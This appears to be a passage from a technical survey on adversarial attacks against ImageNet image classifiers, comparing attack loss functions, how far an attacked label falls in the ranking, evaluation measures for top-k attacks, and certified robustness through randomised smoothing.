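The first part is the margin of $s$. The constant $\kappa$ is a confidence margin, the amount by which some other label must lead before the loss stops falling. Carlini and Wagner set it to 0 in their own attacks. The attack then looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that balances the size of the change against the loss.

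Now let $s$ be "military uniform". Its margin is 4.0 − 5.0 = −1 before the attack starts. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss is the larger of −1 and 0, which is 0, and it can't go lower. The perturbation term is also at its minimum, because $\delta$ is zero. A perfect optimiser would therefore return the unaltered image.

This is the *zero-perturbation problem*. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs "a change of 0 in 20% of cases". This was a minor point for them because their attacks were about the classifier's answer, but it affects a large part of the dataset when the attack is on the salient label. Even the best classifiers in the study by Tsipras and colleagues ranked another label above people's choice on about one image in five, and an attack of this kind would return those images unchanged.

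Some attack software does the same thing by design. In Foolbox, a widely used library of attacks, the user supplies an image, a label and a criterion for success (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017, *Foolbox*). By default, the criterion is that the classifier's answer differs from the label. According to Foolbox's *FAQ* for an older version, if the answer already differs, the software returns the original image as an adversarial example at distance 0 without running the attack.

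These zeros distort averages. Rauber and colleagues measure a model's robustness by the average size of the smallest successful perturbation. If eight images each need a perturbation of size 1 and two count as successes at size 0, the average is 0.8, and the model seems easier to attack than it was on any image actually attacked. Benchmarks have their own rules for images that the model misclassifies before any attack. In *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), for example, accuracy at a budget of zero is the accuracy on unaltered images.

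In the example, any $\kappa$ up to 1 still returns the original image, because "pickelhaube" already leads by 1. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack change the image, but not necessarily by lowering the logit of "military uniform". With $\kappa = 5$ the attack has to widen the lead by 4, and it can do so by raising the logit of "pickelhaube" from 5.0 to 9.0. The probability of "military uniform" then falls to 0.7%, but its logit is still 4.0. The margin is even worse than cross-entropy in this respect, because its gradient puts equal weight on lowering the attacked label's logit and raising the top label's.

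Croce and Hein proposed another loss, the *difference of logits ratio*, which divides the lead over the attacked label by the distance between the first and third logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_s = \frac{\max_{j \neq s} z_j - z_s}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest of all the logits. The division makes the loss immune to rescaling, the trick that defeated cross-entropy above. Croce and Hein write that once the label is out of first place, the loss goes on reducing its score compared with the others. That holds at rank 2, where the loss for "military uniform" is 1/2.5 = 0.4 and a lower logit would increase it. At rank 3 it fails. The attacked label then *is* the third-highest, so the numerator and the denominator are the same number, the loss is exactly 1 whatever the logits are, and the gradient is zero. In the example the attack would push "military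 uniform" just below "rifle" and stall there, unless one of its steps happened to carry the label past the next one down. (For targeted attacks, Croce and Hein changed the denominator precisely to keep the loss from being constant.)

### Objectives that still work

The simplest fix is to minimise the logit $z_s$. The gradient with respect to the logits is 1 for the attacked label and 0 for every other label, whatever the ranking, so the objective is never already satisfied, and raising the score of "pickelhaube" does not help meet it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) instead maximised the raw score, to generate images that a classifier scores highly for a given category. It used the score rather than the probability because lowering the scores of other categories can also raise the probability.

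Minimising the logit rewards only the removal of evidence for the label, so it can lower a competitor's logit even faster. Suppose the attacker darkens the helmet pixels instead of brightening them. After ten pixels, the logit for "pickelhaube" is 4.0 and the logit for "military uniform" is 3.5, but the probability of "military uniform" has risen to 30%. After more than twenty, "military uniform" is the top label. An attacker who needs the top label to stay the same can add a penalty that takes effect whenever another label comes close to "pickelhaube".

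Zhang and colleagues arrived at nearly the same objective from another direction. They wanted an attack that pushes the original top label as far down the list as possible, and noticed that cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner margin both favour whichever competitor is closest. Their *relative cross-entropy* subtracts from the loss for $s$ the average of the losses for all $K$ labels. The logarithm of the sum appears in every one of these losses, so it cancels:

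$$L_s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k L_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k - z_s$$

The remaining loss is the average logit minus the attacked label's logit. With 1,000 labels, the gradient is −0.999 for the attacked label and +0.001 for each of the others, including the top one. These values don't depend on the current scores, so the loss works the same way from rank 2 as from rank 1. However, the attack starts more slowly, as Zhang and colleagues found in their tests, because the loss doesn't direct it towards the nearest competing label.

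In practice the average logit hardly moves. Zhang and colleagues found that the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier add up to almost exactly zero, on both altered and unaltered images. For ResNet-50 the sum was about 0.01, while the sum of the absolute values was about 1,830. They tentatively attribute this to training on cross-entropy. If the average stays near zero, the attack can't meaningfully raise it, so using relative cross-entropy amounts to minimising the label's logit.

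There is also a cheap way to repair ordinary cross-entropy, which is to divide all the logits by a *temperature* before the softmax. Zhang and colleagues prove that a very high temperature turns cross-entropy into their relative version, and a very low one turns it into the Carlini-Wagner margin. A temperature of 2 already makes a large difference in the example. It flattens the probabilities so much that the share of the upward push that goes to "pickelhaube" drops from 87% to 11%. (The drop would be smaller if the other 997 labels were fewer or further behind.)

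The last useful objective is the gap to the $k$-th label. Let $z_{[k]}$ be the $k$-th highest logit among all labels except $s$, and minimise

$$g_k = z_s - z_{[k]}$$

The attacked label is outside the top k exactly when this gap is negative. With $k = 1$, the gap is the ordinary margin, which is negative from the start. With $k = 2$, the comparison is with "rifle" and the gap is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the attack has to make it negative. If a system shows its users five suggestions, $k = 5$ is the natural choice.

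This objective depends on the label's rank, so an attack can meet it by promoting other labels, just as it can with the margin. If the attack raises the logit of "rifle" from 2.5 to 4.1, "military uniform" drops to rank 3 with its logit unchanged and a probability of 20%. The same difficulty arises in *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, where Zhang and Wu extend the Carlini-Wagner loss to fill the first k places with labels of their choice. Their loss has no term for the original label's rank outside those places, so that label may end up just below them.

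The next table shows how each objective would change the logits of the unaltered image, up to a constant factor. A negative number means the attack lowers the logit.

| Objective | Uniform | Pickelhaube | Rifle | Other 997 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.76 | +0.66 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 2 | −0.94 | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.81 |
| Carlini-Wagner margin, κ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
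| Carlini-Wagner margin, κ = 5 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference of logits ratio | −0.40 | +0.24 | +0.16 | 0 |
| Relative cross-entropy | −0.999 | +0.001 | +0.001 | +0.997 |
| Logit | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap to the second other label | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The choice of loss has large effects on real classifiers too. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, every attack changed the top prediction on nearly all images, but the average final rank of the original label ranged from 391 with the Carlini-Wagner margin to 1,000 with relative cross-entropy.

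### What to report with a score drop

The success criterion can matter as much as the objective. Foolbox can count an attack as successful when the answer changes, when a label leaves the top k, or when a label's probability falls below a threshold. These criteria give different results for "military uniform" in the three changes at the start. "The answer is not military uniform" is already true of the original image and becomes false only when the attacker lowers "pickelhaube". "The probability is below 5%" is true whether the attacker raises "pickelhaube" or lowers "military uniform". Only "the label is outside the top 2" identifies the case in which the label's own logit fell, and that is partly luck, as the promoted rifle shows. A success rate is hard to interpret without its criterion, and even with it, the underlying scores are more informative.

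The *logit* before and after the attack shows whether the label itself became weaker. Together with the probability, it also shows how much of the drop in probability came from the label and how much from its competitors, because the cross-entropy formula splits into those two parts. Raising "pickelhaube" increases the loss for "military uniform" by 1.65, all of it from the sum. Lowering "military uniform" increases the loss by 1.76, with 2.0 from the label's own logit and −0.24 from a slightly smaller sum.

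Only the differences between raw logits matter, so a drop of 2 in one label's logit has no effect if every other logit also drops by 2. Subtracting the average logit fixes this, though the average is already close to zero in networks like those Zhang and colleagues tested. The scale of the logits also differs between models. In their five ImageNet classifiers, the standard deviation of the logits ranged from 2.45 to 3.09, so a drop of 2 is relatively larger in some models than in others. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the drops roughly comparable.

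The *probability* also belongs in the report. People find it easier to read, and a logit can respond to evidence that several labels share. *Score-CAM* (2019) describes a method for highlighting the parts of a picture that support a label, and gives an example with a dog and a cat. The highlighted area for "cat" covered both animals when the method used raw logits, but mainly the cat when it used softmax values, even though the classifier ranked the dog first. So the logit is the better measure of whether a label's evidence went down, but the probability can be the better measure of whether the evidence still favours that label over another.

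Probabilities are uninformative near zero, however. Suppose one attack pushes the logit of "military uniform" to −2 and a stronger one pushes it to −6. The probabilities are 0.08% and 0.001%, and most tables would print both as 0.1% or less. The same problem arises in research on the inner workings of language models. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how these models choose among multiple-choice answers, uses both measures, partly because a component that pushes an answer's logit below average can look the same as one that does nothing when softmax brings both probabilities close to zero. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), switching from logit differences to probabilities changed which word of a prompt seemed to matter most for recalling a fact, and by how much.

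*Rank* is the measure that matters when a system shows a fixed number of labels, but it changes in jumps. In the example, "military uniform" is at rank 3 for any logit between 2.5 and −4.6. Just below −4.6 it falls to rank 1,000, because the other 997 labels are all tied there. Real logits aren't tied, but they cluster around the average. If ResNet-50's logits followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.45, about 160 labels would lie in a one-unit range near the middle, and a drop of 0.1 there would lower a label by about 16 places. Two attacks can therefore differ by a hundred ranks when their scores differ only slightly.

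The result also has to include the label's starting rank. *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) introduced a measure called Old Label's New Rank, which is the rank of the original top label after an attack. This measure doesn't need a starting rank because the original top label always starts at 1. The paper averages it over the images whose top prediction changed, so the average would exclude an attack that moved "military uniform" from rank 2 to rank 400 but left "pickelhaube" on top.

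This is one reason to record whether the top label changed, what replaced it, and how its score moved. If the top label changed, the replacement may be the label under attack. If it stayed the same but its logit rose sharply, that rise probably caused much of the drop in the attacked label's probability. The top label's probability alone may not show the rise. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) tracked attacks step by step and found that the leading label's probability reached 100% after a couple of steps, while its logit kept climbing.

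Finally, a drop in the label's score should be compared with the change caused by random noise of the same size on the same image. A little random noise seldom changes a confident classifier's top prediction, so a changed prediction is already some evidence that the attack had an effect. But any perturbation changes a label's score at least slightly, and if the label is in second place, the score may well fall.

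Testing with random noise is already standard advice for evaluating defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image to check that noise succeeds less often than a white-box attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) still lists this test among widely accepted practices and criticises the evaluation of a defence called Sabre for omitting it. When the attack's goal is to lower a label's score, the natural equivalent is to compare the drop it causes in logit, probability and rank with the whole distribution of drops under random noise.

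Random noise can have the same maximum change per pixel as an attack but a smaller total size. Foolbox can draw uniform noise repeatedly, 100 times by default, with either measure fixed. An attack that uses signed steps tends to move many pixel values by the full budget $\epsilon$, while noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ mostly moves them by less. If the attack moves every value by the full amount, this noise has only about 58% of the attack's total size, which makes the attack look better than it should. Moving each value by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random gives a control that matches on both measures.

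## Attacks on ImageNet classifiers: how far the original label falls

An attack that changes a classifier's top prediction often leaves the original label in second or third place. How far the label falls depends on the attack's loss function and on how much the attack may alter the image, and many published comparisons vary both at once. In nearly all the experiments, the attacked label starts at rank 1, so the results are only indirect evidence about labels that start lower.

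### Measuring the fall

The usual measure of an attack is its *fooling rate*, the share of images whose top label changes. This rate doesn't distinguish a swap of the first two labels from a complete reshuffle of the list. Ganeshan and colleagues proposed two measures that do. One is the Old Label's New Rank, described earlier, and the other is *New Label's Old Rank*, the rank that the new top label had before the attack. Suppose an attack changes the soldier's top label from "pickelhaube" to "hammer", previously at rank 300, and "pickelhaube" falls to rank 40. The first measure is then 40 and the second is 300. A swap of the first two labels scores 2 on both.

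Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, extended the fooling rate instead. Their *fooling rate at rank K* counts an attack as successful only if the original top label ends up outside the top K:

$$\mathrm{FR@}K = \frac{\text{number of images whose original top label ends at a rank below } K}{\text{number of images}}$$

The fraction of attacked images whose original label falls outside the top K predictions is the ordinary fooling rate when K = 1. Plotting this fraction against K shows how the label's final ranks are distributed, which an average rank does not show.

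All of these measures track the label that the classifier ranked first before the attack. The *interest class rank* of Zhang and colleagues is instead the rank, after the attack, of whichever label the attacker cares about. In their untargeted attacks, that label is the dataset label, even when the classifier originally ranked another label first.

Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun (2022), in *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks using NDCG and reciprocal rank*, adapted two measures from research on search engines. The *reciprocal rank* of a search result is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Their version also takes account of the label's probability. A label at rank $R$ with probability $P$ scores

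$$\frac{1 + P}{1 + R}$$

and a label outside the top k (usually the top 5) scores 0. The label at rank $R$ can't have a probability above $1/R$, so its score always lies between $1/(R+1)$ and $1/R$, and a higher probability never makes up for a lower rank. In their example, a photograph of a toy poodle, one attack moved "toy poodle" to second place with a probability of 0.428, for a score of 0.476. A stronger attack pushed it out of the top 5, for a score of 0.

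This score also works for a label that starts below the top prediction, if the starting score is reported. In the worked example, "military uniform" scores 0.41 before any attack. Raising "pickelhaube" by 2 reduces the score to 0.35, and lowering "military uniform" itself by 2 reduces it to 0.26.

The other measure, *normalised discounted cumulative gain* or NDCG, judges the whole list. Each label gets a relevance based on its score for the unaltered image, and labels with a very low probability there get a relevance of zero. The measure then goes down the list produced by the attacked image and adds up the relevances, giving less weight to each further place:

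$$\mathrm{DCG}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2^{rel_i} - 1}{\log(1+i)}$$

The NDCG is that sum divided by the same sum for the unaltered image. For the poodle, "toy poodle" and "miniature poodle" have relevances of 0.505 and 0.495, and all other labels have zero. Swapping the two lowers the NDCG over the first two places only to 0.995. The stronger attack moved "miniature poodle" to fourth place and "toy poodle" to eleventh, which gives an NDCG of 0.433 over the first twelve places.

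NDCG is less useful for following one particular label. Brama and colleagues based most of their comparisons on only the first place in the ranking. By that measure, an attack that pushed "military uniform" from rank 2 to rank 400 and left "pickelhaube" on top would score 1, the same as no attack.

### The same budget with different losses

Ganeshan and colleagues compared four attacks, each of which ran for five iterations and could change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255. Three are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). The first raises the cross-entropy loss of the original top label, the second uses the Carlini-Wagner margin, and the third pushes the classifier towards the label it originally gave the lowest probability.

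The fourth is their own *Feature Disruptive Attack*, or FDA, which uses the network's internal activations instead of its output scores. At each layer, it compares every activation with the average across channels at the same position. It lowers the activations that were above average on the unaltered image, on the assumption that they support the current prediction, and raises the rest.

In each cell of the table, the first number is the Old Label's New Rank and the second is the New Label's Old Rank. Both are averages over the images whose top label changed.

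| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, Carlini-Wagner margin | PGD, least likely label | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 308 / 57 | 29 / 6 | 218 / 540 | 455 / 433 |
| ResNet-152 | 247 / 21 | 22 / 5 | 90 / 594 | 380 / 413 |
| Inception-V3 | 525 / 62 | 64 / 22 | 92 / 599 | 669 / 550 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 314 / 75 | 44 / 45 | 67 / 314 | 488 / 493 |
| PNASNet | 336 / 124 | 71 / 59 | 119 / 319 | 512 / 474 |

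On VGG-16, the cross-entropy and margin attacks had the same fooling rate, each changing the top label on 99.9% of images. The original label fell much further with the cross-entropy attack, to an average rank of 308, compared with 29 for the margin attack.

When an attack replaces the top label with an unlikely one, the old label falls less far than the new one rises. In the least-likely-label attack on ResNet-152, the new top label had started at an average rank of 594, while the old label fell only to an average rank of 90. This attack changed the top label on 88% of images, compared with more than 99% for the other two PGD attacks, so its averages come from a somewhat different set of images.

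With the margin loss, a larger budget pushes the original label only slightly further down the ranking. Ganeshan and colleagues doubled both the pixel limit and the number of iterations on a model trained to resist attacks. The original label's average rank went from 78 to 302 with cross-entropy, but only from 11 to 15 with the margin loss, even though the margin attack now changed the top label on 98% of images.

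The network can also retain much of the information about the original image after an attack changes the top label. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked Inception-V3 and gave the altered images to a caption generator built on a retrained copy of that network. The captions' score for agreement with human captions fell from 103 to 48 under PGD with cross-entropy and to 5 under FDA, compared with 3 for pure noise.

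The comparison by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, also used a fixed budget, 16 steps out of 255. Cross-entropy pushed the dataset label to rank 753 on average, compared with 391 for the Carlini-Wagner margin and 1,000 for relative cross-entropy. The margin figure is uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists it as 56, with cross-entropy still at 753. That table also includes results for different temperatures. Dividing the logits by 2 moved the label's average rank under cross-entropy from 753 to 947, and dividing by 8 moved it to almost 1,000.

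These ranks apply only to the network that the attacker had full access to. When Zhang and colleagues tested images made on ResNet-50 on another network, DenseNet-121, all three losses fooled it about equally often, on 75% to 77% of images. The dataset label's average rank was 15 for the margin, 34 for cross-entropy and 72 for relative cross-entropy. The losses kept the same order as on ResNet-50, but most of the drop in rank disappeared. Adding random noise to the altered images also reduced the drop on ResNet-50 itself, where the average rank under relative cross-entropy rose from 1,000 to 201.

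### Attacks that stop at the boundary

The DeepFool attack searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's top label. It treats the boundaries between labels as flat near the image, finds the nearest one and takes the shortest step across it. Real boundaries are curved, so it may have to repeat this a few times, but it stops as soon as the top label changes.

Mopuri and colleagues ran DeepFool on 10,000 validation images that the classifiers got right. On all four networks they tested, it never pushed the original label below rank 3, and it almost always just swapped the top two labels. The Carlini-Wagner attack gave much the same results.

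PGD pushed the original label much further down the ranking than DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner did. Mopuri and colleagues summarised each attack by the area under its curve of FR@K, for K up to 100. PGD scored between 0.68 and 0.83, depending on the network, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner both scored 0.02. Even a *universal perturbation*, a single pattern added to every image, scored between 0.28 and 0.40.

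Zhang and Wu found a similar gap on ResNet-50, using 1,000 images that three networks all classified correctly. Their Carlini-Wagner attack targeted a random label. The short search ran 30 steps for each of nine values of the constant that balances perturbation size against the loss, and the long search ran 1,000 steps for each. The other attacks were untargeted. FGSM takes a single signed gradient step, and the attack in the last row takes ten steps with momentum.

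| Attack | Success rate | Original label still in top 5 | Still in top 10 | Still in top 100 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, short search | 99.9% | 50.5% | 66.3% | 95.1% | 20.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, long search | 100% | 87.0% | 96.1% | 100% | 2.6 |
| FGSM | 80.7% | 37.8% | 52.8% | 89.2% | 44.2 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 100% | 6.7% | 12.0% | 43.9% | 306.5 |
| Momentum, 10 steps | 99.9% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 32.3% | 404.4 |

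The average of 2.6 can't be right if the top label counts as rank 1, because the shares in the same row imply an average of at least 3. Zhang and Wu probably counted from 0, so the average would be 3.6 when counting from 1. The PGD average is above 300, but the original label was still in the top 100 on 44% of the images, so a minority of very large falls must account for much of that average.

The Carlini-Wagner attack pushed the original label down less when it searched longer. The attack minimises the size of the perturbation, so extra steps bring the image closer to the decision boundary, where the original label scores only slightly below the new top label. In separate runs on the same network, the average L2 norm of the perturbation, with pixel values from 0 to 1, was 1.27 after the short search and 0.52 after the long one, compared with 14.2 for PGD.

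Zhang and Wu's comparison of PGD with the Carlini-Wagner attack mixes the effects of two differences. PGD's loss keeps lowering the original label's score, while the Carlini-Wagner loss stops falling once the target label has the highest score. PGD also changes the image much more.

Mopuri and colleagues didn't fully equalise the perturbation sizes either. PGD could change each colour value by at most 10 steps out of 255, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner had no such limit, but they chose a Carlini-Wagner variant whose average perturbation was comparable with the others. They found that a higher learning rate made this attack push the original label further down the ranking but also visibly distorted the images.

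The equal-budget results of Ganeshan and colleagues roughly isolate the effect of the loss. Switching from the margin loss to cross-entropy multiplied the original label's final rank by 5 to 11 on the five networks in the table. In Zhang and Wu's results, the average rank for PGD is about 100 times that for the long Carlini-Wagner search. Most of the difference that the loss doesn't explain probably comes from the size of the perturbation.

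The original label may also be easier to restore when it stays close to the top of the ranking. Brama and colleagues tested a defence that randomly switches off part of the network in VGG-19. It recovered the correct label for about 20% of images after untargeted attacks, which had mostly changed the top prediction, but for fewer than 10% after targeted attacks, which had changed much more of the ranking. Two other defences, retraining on attacked images and reducing the number of colour levels, were less sensitive to the type of attack.

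### Choosing all of the top k

If a system shows five labels, an attacker who wants to remove one of them needs to fill all five places with others. Zhang and Wu's extension of the Carlini-Wagner loss, mentioned earlier, does this with labels in a chosen order. For target labels $t_1, \dots, t_k$, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\left(0,\; \max_{j \notin \{t_1,\dots,t_i\}} z_j - \min_{j \in \{t_1,\dots,t_i\}} z_j\right)$$

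The first term is zero when $t_1$ ranks above every other label. The second is zero when $t_1$ and $t_2$ both rank above all the rest, and so on. The order is correct when every term is zero.

Their second method, *adversarial distillation*, specifies a probability for all 1,000 labels. It gives the first target a logit of 10, the second 9.7, the third 9.4, and so on in steps of 0.3. Every other label gets a logit between about −1 and 1, depending on how similar its name is to the targets' names, measured by word vectors. A softmax turns these logits into a target distribution. With three targets and no similarity between names, the targets get 43%, 32% and 24%, and the other 997 labels share the remaining 2%. The attack then minimises the difference between this distribution and the classifier's own (their *Kullback-Leibler divergence*), together with the size of the perturbation.

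Unlike the extended margin, the adversarial distillation loss specifies where the original label should fall, which is far below the targets. With the short search and five random targets, it succeeded on 81% of attempts against ResNet-50, compared with 29% for the extended margin. With the long search, both always succeeded, but adversarial distillation needed a smaller perturbation (1.35 against 2.16). Neither succeeded on most attempts with 20 or more target labels.

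Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, got further with a method called RisingAttacK. It writes the desired order as a set of inequalities between logits and looks for the smallest change to the image that satisfies them all. Each iteration has several steps:

1. Compute how every pixel affects the logits of the targets and their main competitors, and treat those effects as linear near the current image.
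2. Use a singular value decomposition, which breaks these effects into independent directions, to find the few directions in the image that can change the order.
3. Solve for the smallest combination of those directions that satisfies the inequalities.
4. Cap the most extreme 0.5% of the pixel changes, which tend to be errors of the linear approximation.

Since a real network isn't linear, the method then recomputes the effects at the new image and repeats. Until it finds a valid solution, it uses the smallest step from the current altered image, to reach one quickly. After that, it minimizes the change from the original image instead, to shrink the perturbation.

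The table gives the success rate and average total size on ResNet-50. QuadAttacK is an earlier method that Paniagua and colleagues used for comparison. The adversarial distillation figures are from Zhang and Wu, who used different test images and ran their long search for up to 9,000 steps.

| Places filled | Adversarial distillation, long search | QuadAttacK, 60 steps | RisingAttacK, 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
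| 1 | 100%, size 0.47 | 100%, size 1.44 | 99.9%, size 0.61 |
| 5 | 100%, size 1.35 | 99.7%, size 4.00 | 95.6%, size 1.15 |
| 10 | 98.4%, size 3.45 | 98.7%, size 6.52 | 99.4%, size 2.08 |
| 20 | mostly failed | 83.4%, size 10.09 | 83.1%, size 3.75 |
| 30 | mostly failed | 20.8%, size 11.81 | 66.4%, size 7.03 |

(Paniagua and colleagues' own table has the column headings for two measures of size the wrong way round. The sizes here are corrected for that.)

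RisingAttacK's main advantage is its smaller perturbations. Its success rate is not always better. On the vision transformer ViT-B, it filled five places on only 57% of attempts, against 99.8% for QuadAttacK. Paniagua and colleagues still rate it higher there, because their overall score multiplies the ratio of success rates by the ratio of perturbation sizes. The sizes are averaged over successful attempts only, so a method that fails on the hard images can seem to need smaller perturbations than it does.

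An attack that fills the top 30 places with other labels guarantees that the original label ranks 31st or lower. PGD gives no such guarantee. In Zhang and Wu's test, it moved the original label to an average rank above 300 but left it in the top 10 on 12% of images. Ordered attacks don't try to push the label lower than necessary, though, and controlling the order of 30 other labels is a lot of unnecessary work for an attacker who only wants to push one down.

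The starting rank of the *target* labels matters too. With the extended margin and the short search, Zhang and Wu succeeded on 93% of images when the five targets were the highest-scoring wrong labels, and on 13% when they were the lowest-scoring. Paniagua and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring labels were no harder to promote than random ones. This is not very surprising, because most of the 1,000 labels have very low scores.

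### Leaving the top k with only the scores

Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, studied the simpler aim of getting the original label out of the top K, whatever replaces it. Their attacker can't see inside the classifier and knows only the probability it returns for every label. The quantity that guides the attack is

$$F = P_{[K]} - P_s$$

where $P_s$ is the original label's probability and $P_{[K]}$ is the K-th highest probability among the other labels. This is the gap to the k-th label from the worked example, with probabilities instead of logits and the sign reversed. The original label is outside the top K when $F$ is positive.

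Without gradients, the attack estimates which direction raises $F$. It adds small, smooth noise patterns to the image one at a time, 30 at first, and queries the classifier for each. It then sums the patterns, weighting each by how much it changed $F$, and moves the image in the resulting direction until the label leaves the top K. A binary search between this image and the original finds a point on the boundary. From there, the attack estimates the direction again and moves along a semicircle to another boundary point closer to the original image, repeating this until it runs out of queries.

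Reza and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. These are the success rates with 30,000 queries per image, for three limits on the total size of the perturbation:

| Original label must leave | Size up to 1 | Size up to 2 | Size up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top 1 | 87.9% | 99.3% | 100% |
| the top 2 | 74.8% | 97.2% | 100% |
| the top 3 | 67.8% | 93.9% | 99.6% |
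| the top 4 | 61.3% | 92.6% | 99.4% |

At the tightest limit, the original label stayed in the top 4 for about three in ten of the images whose top prediction the attack could change. At a size of 4, the attack pushed the label out of the top 4 almost as often as out of the top 1. The number of queries also matters. With 5,000 queries and the tightest limit, the success rate was 61% for pushing the label out of the top 1 and 25% for pushing it out of the top 4.

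Replacing the whole top 4 with four given labels, in any order, was much harder. It worked for only 63% of images, even with 40,000 queries and a perturbation size of up to 4.

### Starting below first place

Mopuri, Zhang and Wu, Paniagua, Reza, and Brama, with their colleagues, all discarded images that their classifiers got wrong, so the attacked label started at rank 1 on every image. It also always started at rank 1 for Ganeshan and colleagues, because their measure tracks whichever label the classifier ranked first before the attack.

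The results show that an ordinary attack is likely to promote the second-ranked label. DeepFool swapped the first two labels on almost every image. The margin attack in Ganeshan and colleagues' comparison produced new top labels with an average original rank of 5 or 6 on VGG-16 and ResNet-152. If a classifier ranks "military uniform" second for the soldier, a minimal attack on "pickelhaube" would probably make "military uniform" the top label.

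Cross-entropy attacks may not cause such large falls for a label that starts second, because most of the upward push then goes to the label already ranked first, as in the worked example.

Relative cross-entropy should work from any starting rank, and Zhang and colleagues' results include some direct evidence for this. ResNet-50 had misclassified some of their 1,000 images, so the dataset label did not start in first place on those. The dataset label's average final rank was 1,000.00, so it must have finished last, or almost last, on those images too. The original *top* label's average final rank was 980, which implies that the dataset label started below first place on at least 20 or so images. This sample is small and the perturbation budget was large, but the result suggests that a suitable loss can push down a label that starts below first place.

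It is harder to estimate how large a perturbation such an attack needs, and none of these studies measured it. GSBA^K with K = 1 would need no perturbation for "military uniform", because $F$ is positive from the start, so K has to be at least the label's starting rank. With K = 2, the label needs to fall behind only one more competitor, "rifle". A label that starts first has to fall behind two, so the 74.8% success rate for leaving the top 2 may underestimate the rate for a label that starts second. But the third label may be far behind, and images with two strong labels may differ from the correctly classified images in the test.

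### Guarantees for a label at any rank

A failed attack doesn't prove that a label is safe, since a better attack might succeed. *Certified* robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a given size can have a particular effect. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2020) proves such a guarantee for whether a label stays in the top k. The guarantee applies to any label, including one that was never first.

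*Randomised smoothing* turns an ordinary classifier into a smoothed classifier, which ranks labels by their share of votes. The method adds different random noise to each of many copies of the image, and the ordinary classifier's top label for each copy counts as one vote.

A small perturbation can change these shares only to a limited extent, because the noisy copies of the altered image largely overlap with those of the original. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a label has a share $p$, then a perturbation of total size $r$ can raise the share to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma)$ and lower it to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The attacked label must stay in the top k as long as its lowest possible share is above the highest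 possible share of its k-th strongest competitor. This holds for every perturbation smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_s) - \Phi^{-1}(p_{[k]})\right)$$

where $p_s$ is the attacked label's share and $p_{[k]}$ is the k-th largest share among the others. The full theorem also uses the fact that several competitors can't all gain votes independently, which sometimes gives a larger radius. In practice the shares are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies, so the calculation uses cautious bounds on them and has a small, known chance of error.

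Suppose "pickelhaube" gets 60% of the votes for the soldier, "military uniform" 30% and "rifle" 6%. With k = 1, "military uniform" isn't first, so the formula is negative and there is no guarantee. With k = 2, the competitor is "rifle" and $R$ is 0.52$\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, no perturbation with a total size below 0.26 can push "military uniform" out of the top 2. If the next label has 2% of the votes, no perturbation below 0.38 can push it out of the top 3.

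On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues guaranteed that the dataset label would stay in the top 5 for 62.8% of test images under any perturbation with a total size below 0.5. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, had guaranteed that the label would stay first for 49% of images at the same size. Zhang and Wu's long Carlini-Wagner search needed perturbations with an average size of 0.52 to put a random label first on an unprotected ResNet-50. PGD and the larger ordered attacks use perturbations well above the size these guarantees cover.

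In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Jia, Wang and colleagues considered an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount. Their classifier takes a vote over copies of the image that each keep only a random selection of pixels. For 69.2% of ImageNet images, it guaranteed that the dataset label would be in the top 3 when the attacker could change five pixels.

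The guarantee concerns the label's rank in the vote, which can differ from its rank on the original image. Only the top label of each noisy copy gets a vote. If the ordinary classifier ranks "military uniform" second on every copy, that label gets no votes and the method can't guarantee it a place, however close its score was to that of "pickelhaube".

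## Robustness benchmarks: which images and which mistakes are counted

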